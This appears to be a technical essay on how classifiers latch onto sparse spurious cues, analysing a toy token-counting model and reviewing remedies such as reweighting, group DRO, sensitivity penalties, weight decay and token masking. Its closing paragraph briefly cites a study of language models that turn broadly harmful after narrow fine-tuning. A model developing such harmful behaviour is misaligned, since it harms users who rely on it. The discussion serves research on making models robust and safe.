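As before, the sparse types have weights ±u and the frequent types have weights ±v. An ordinary input scores d·v + n_s·u for its label, and a conflicting input scores d·v − n_s·u. The minimum-norm solution minimises 2u² + 2mv² while giving every input a score of at least 1.

The conflicting inputs require d·v to be at least 1 + n_s·u, so a positive u adds to the sum and also forces v to be larger. A negative u has the same two effects, except that the ordinary inputs are what force v to be larger. The sum is smallest when u = 0 and v = 1/d, which ignores the sparse token completely. The share of conflicting examples doesn't appear in this calculation, so a 1% share has the same final effect as a 40% share.

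This solution separates the classes by a much narrower margin. In setting A, the sum of squared weights rises from 0.22 to 32, which makes the margin about 12 times narrower relative to the length of the weight vector.

The calculation assumes that the conflicting examples are too varied to memorise. Each one contains 47 other tokens, and small changes to their weights could correct a single example while e1 still determined the predictions for all the others. With a vocabulary of 59 types, the token-counting model has too few weights to do this for hundreds of examples. The transformer has separate head weights for each position, so it could probably memorise more.

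### Why it can take so long

If a share q of the examples conflict, some of the updates to the sparse token's weight cancel. After one step of gradient descent, the contributions are

sparse : frequent = n_s²(1 − 2q) : d²/m

In setting A, this ratio is 9(1 − 2q) to 0.0625, so the sparse token dominates until q exceeds 49.65%. In the proposed setting (1, 17, 3, 20), it would dominate only until q exceeds 27.5%.

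Further training slowly shifts the balance toward the frequent token. The sparse contribution soon settles near ln((1 − q)/q), where the pull from the ordinary examples equals the opposite pull from the conflicting ones. The frequent contribution keeps growing, and the model gets the conflicting examples right once it exceeds the sparse contribution. The last column below gives the training time (steps times learning rate) needed to reach that point in setting A with very small steps.

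| Share of conflicting examples | Sparse contribution after one step | Frequent contribution after one step | Training time until conflicting examples are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.82 | 0.0625 | about 5,300 |
| 10% | 7.2 | 0.0625 | about 320 |
| 25% | 4.5 | 0.0625 | about 83 |
| 40% | 1.8 | 0.0625 | about 25 |

Without conflicting examples, the same model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 after a training time of 2.3. When 10% of the training examples conflict, its training accuracy reaches 90% almost immediately and stays there for a long time. Someone who stopped training when accuracy levelled off would conclude that the conflicting examples had no effect.

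In this model, the sparse token's contribution falls towards half of ln((1 − q)/q), or about 1.1 for q = 10%, while the frequent token's contribution grows without limit. The sparse token's share of the total therefore tends to zero, although its weight never reaches zero.

Creating conflicting examples requires knowing which token to reverse. It also means deciding that the model should ignore that token, which reduces accuracy if the token is a legitimate signal. Suppose that, in real use, the sparse token is right 90% of the time and the majority of frequent tokens only 80%. A model trained to ignore the sparse token and follow the majority would be ten percentage points less accurate than one that followed the sparse token.

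### Giving conflicting examples more weight

If conflicting examples are scarce, a trainer can multiply their loss by some factor k. Early training then proceeds as if their share were

kq/(1 − q + kq)

With q = 10%, upweighting by a factor of 6 raises the effective share to 40%. If the weights are rescaled to average one, this upweighting reduces the training time in setting A from about 320 to about 25.

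A factor of 9 cancels the sparse contribution at the first step. The frequent tokens dominate that step only if the factor is between about 8.9 and 9.1. Above this range, the sparse token gets a weight with the wrong sign and briefly outweighs the frequent tokens on ordinary inputs. Later training corrects the error, so the factor doesn't have to be exact.

Reweighting examples has much less effect on where training ends, because multiplying an example's loss doesn't change the score that the minimum-norm solution must give it. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) cites evidence that weighting doesn't affect neural networks trained with logistic-type losses unless the trainer adds regularisation or stops early.

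*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) shows the difference in timing with a small convolutional network trained on two digits with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Under the ordinary loss, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40, but the rare ones only by step 183. With reweighting, it learned all these distinctions at a similar pace, with balanced progress by step 70. In the paper's simplified theoretical model, both versions end at the same solution. The experiment varied the frequency of labels rather than cues, but the token-counting model shows the same pattern.

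Memorisation complicates the advice to train for longer. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned BERT on CivilComments, where non-toxic comments outnumber toxic ones by almost eight to one, and gave the rarer class more weight or sampled it more often. During long training, worst-group accuracy collapsed to no better than without balancing. They think the model overfitted the small group because it saw it so often, and they found that well-timed early stopping appears to prevent the collapse. Someone who reweights a few conflicting examples could therefore stop training before the frequent tokens take over, or continue until the network has memorised the exceptions.

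### Balancing groups in practice

Group methods apply the same idea to real data. They divide the training set by label and cue, for example into contradictions with and without negation words. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) gives more weight to whichever group currently has the highest loss. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) compares such methods on BERT, taking the figures for existing methods from earlier work. Its method, SCER, also penalises the classifier for relying on directions in which the network's internal features differ between groups with the same label.

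| Training method | CivilComments, average accuracy | CivilComments, worst group | MultiNLI, average accuracy | MultiNLI, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.4% | 63.7% | 80.9% | 66.8% |
| Group DRO | 81.8% | 70.6% | 81.1% | 76.0% |
| Resampling | 82.2% | 73.3% | 77.2% | 72.3% |
| SCER | 81.7% | 74.0% | 80.4% | 76.8% |

On CivilComments, all three alternatives lowered average accuracy by more than three points. Mentions of demographic groups correlate with toxicity in that dataset, so a model that relies on them less loses some accuracy on similar data. On MultiNLI, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by nine points without lowering average accuracy.

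These methods work poorly when there are hardly any conflicting examples. In an image experiment from the same paper, a digit's colour matched its label in 80% to 99% of cases. At 95%, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 70.7%, but at 99% it fell to 38.7%, and SCER's fell to 56.0%. When one group was missing, resampling reached only 16.3%. In setting A, every conflicting group is missing, so there are no conflicting examples to reweight.

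Group labels require someone to have identified the cue, but several methods try to find the conflicting examples automatically. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) flags training images whose predictions are unusually sensitive to perturbation, then retrains with more weight on them. In a single run on one dataset, Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8% and lowered accuracy on the majority groups by one or two points, although the method flagged about twice as many images as it should have. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) needs group labels only for its validation data and is competitive with similar methods on CivilComments. Both methods work only if the training data contains conflicting examples.

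If the training data contains no counterexamples, someone has to collect or create them. In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that evidence chosen to challenge a known error corrected it better than the same amount of general data. Their tests used image classification and a simulated search for the best experiment. They stress that this isn't a method for discovering unknown errors.

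Another option is to edit the cue at inference time. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) use a second model to rewrite each input with every possible value of the cue, then average the classifier's predictions over the rewrites. Across six language models and two text benchmarks, their best procedure often performed nearly as well as fine-tuning on balanced data, without access to the weights or any labelled examples. The method requires knowing the cue, and it discards any legitimate information the cue carries.

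The proof behind this method requires each value of the cue to occur with both labels in training, which isn't true in setting A. The token-counting model would still get the right answer there, but barely. Its scores for the two versions of an input are 9.06 and −8.94, and the average probability of the right label is 0.500008. Averaging the scores instead gives 0.06, the same score as removing the sparse token. Averaging couldn't help a network that had learned nothing about the frequent tokens.

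### Penalising sensitivity

Vasudeva and colleagues tried to make a vision transformer more robust by lowering its sensitivity, which is how often a random change to one token changes the prediction. They used two methods on CIFAR-10. The first added images with Gaussian noise to the training set and kept their original labels. The second added noise to one randomly chosen patch and penalised the squared difference between the network's outputs for the original and noisy images.

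Both methods lowered sensitivity and improved accuracy on corrupted versions of the test images, particularly those with noise or blur. The gains on noisy images were expected because the network had trained on similar noise. The penalty also reduced the share of predictions altered by random changes to the network's parameters, from 53% to 40%. Neither method requires knowing which features are misleading.

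For the same reason, neither can be expected to help in setting A. The sparse rule already has a sensitivity of 0 there, whereas a random replacement changes the majority rule's answer about 29% of the time. A penalty on changed predictions would therefore push the network towards the sparse token.

A penalty on changes in the *output* has the same problem. Suppose we scale both rules so that a training input scores 1, and then replace one of the input's tokens with a random token from the 59-type vocabulary. The average squared change in the score is about 0.64 for the majority rule and 0.010 for the sparse rule, so the penalty is about 60 times as large for the majority rule.

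Reversing the sign of the penalty, so that training rewards sensitivity, might work better. Peters and colleagues freed transformers from an overly simple solution this way, though only within a narrow range of reward strengths. The reward would favour the majority rule in setting A and the sparse token in setting B, so whoever trains the model would have to know which setting applied. Even where the reward worked, it would move the model from a rule that survives any single random token replacement to one that often doesn't.

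### Weight decay, input noise and gradient clipping

Yang and colleagues, whose image classifiers learned a planted pattern from a few examples, also tested three general-purpose remedies. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, input noise adds random values to the pixels, and gradient clipping limits the size of updates.

At suitable strengths, weight decay and input noise reduced the pattern's effect and improved accuracy on images that contained it, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary images. Gradient clipping reduced the effect only when it also lowered accuracy on ordinary images. This may be because clipping limits how much the network changes in one training step but doesn't stop many small changes from adding up. None of the three methods removed the effect completely. Two methods for making a trained network forget particular examples were ineffective.

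In the token-counting model, weight decay affects rare cues most because fewer examples increase their weights. A cue's weight stops growing when weight decay shrinks it as fast as the examples containing it increase it. If weight decay removes 0.001 of each weight per unit of training time, a cue present in every example settles at a weight of about 5.2. A cue in 20 of 10,000 reviews settles at only 0.67, even if nothing else predicts the label in those reviews. It then gives the correct label a probability of 0.66, whereas without weight decay the probability would approach 1.

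Input noise can have a similar effect by making each example's features more variable. Under Lim and colleagues' formula for clustered data, a cluster with a variance of 0.0001 and 0.1% of the examples has a final weight of 0.91. Adding noise with a variance of 0.01 would reduce that weight to 0.09, while a cluster with the same original variance and 45% of the examples would still have a weight of 0.98.

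Weight decay and noise don't require anyone to identify the cue, but they treat accidental and useful rare cues the same way. The word "unwatchable" might appear in only 20 reviews and be an excellent sign that a review is negative, yet weight decay would suppress it as strongly as an accidental cue.

They also don't help with the sparse token in setting A, which appears in every example of its class. In the token-counting model, weight decay makes both tokens' contributions smaller, but their ratio still settles at 9 to 0.0625, however strong the decay is.

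### Masking input tokens

Hiding random tokens during training could also keep the network from always depending on the same one. In *Token Masking Improves Transformer-Based Text Classification*, Xu, Bowen and Taheri (2025) randomly replaced input tokens with a mask token while training. They tested three pretrained transformers on text that mixed two languages. On sentiment analysis, masking 10% of tokens raised the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that also reflects performance on rarer classes, from 0.510 to 0.527 for multilingual BERT and from 0.520 to 0.532 for TinyLlama. Masking half of them lowered TinyLlama's score to 0.431. The gains from light masking don't show that the models relied less on misleading tokens, because the experiment didn't include a known cue.

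Random masking would probably reinforce the choice the network already makes. In setting A, masking at a rate of 10% hides all three copies of the sparse token in only one input in 1,000. The frequent tokens have a margin of only one, so masking leaves them tied or favouring the wrong label in about 22% of inputs. The network would therefore rely more on the sparse token, which is by far the more dependable. In setting B, masking hides the single sparse copy in 10% of inputs but overturns the frequent majority in fewer than one in 10,000, so the network would rely more on the frequent tokens.

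Hiding every copy of the sparse token at once, while leaving the frequent tokens alone, would instead produce inputs that require d·v to be at least 1. The minimum-norm solution would then again set u to zero. But this method requires knowing which token to hide.

Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, try to choose the tokens automatically. During fine-tuning of RoBERTa, their method uses a gradient-based measure to find the quarter of tokens in each text that contribute most to the loss, then penalises the network for relying on them. They trained on three kinds of text and tested on a fourth. When the fourth was Twitter posts, the F1 score was 0.244 lower than on the training domains, compared with 0.261 lower when the method chose tokens at random and 0.248 lower with Group DRO, which needs domain labels.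 The spread between runs was about 0.02, so the advantage is uncertain, and the choice of tokens made little difference when the test domain was one of the other three.

In setting A, this method would probably flag the sparse token without being told which token it is, because that token dominates the prediction. But it would also penalise a legitimate word that dominates. In a review that says "superb" once and little else that is informative, "superb" is the token the method is most likely to flag. Harkare and colleagues found that F1 on the training domains stayed above 0.91, so the penalty didn't prevent their models from using genuine sentiment words.

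*TAME* (2026) reports a larger difference between targeted and random masking. It studies language models that develop broadly harmful behaviour after narrow fine-tuning, and it removes the training signal on selected tokens instead of hiding them from the input. In a Llama model, removing 40% of the signal at random reduced the rate of harmful answers from 8.6% to 8.0%, while removing the 40% that scored highest on an attribution measure reduced it to 0.4%. This task differs greatly from choosing between two tokens in a classifier, but the result supports the prediction that the choice of tokens to mask can matter much more than the number masked.
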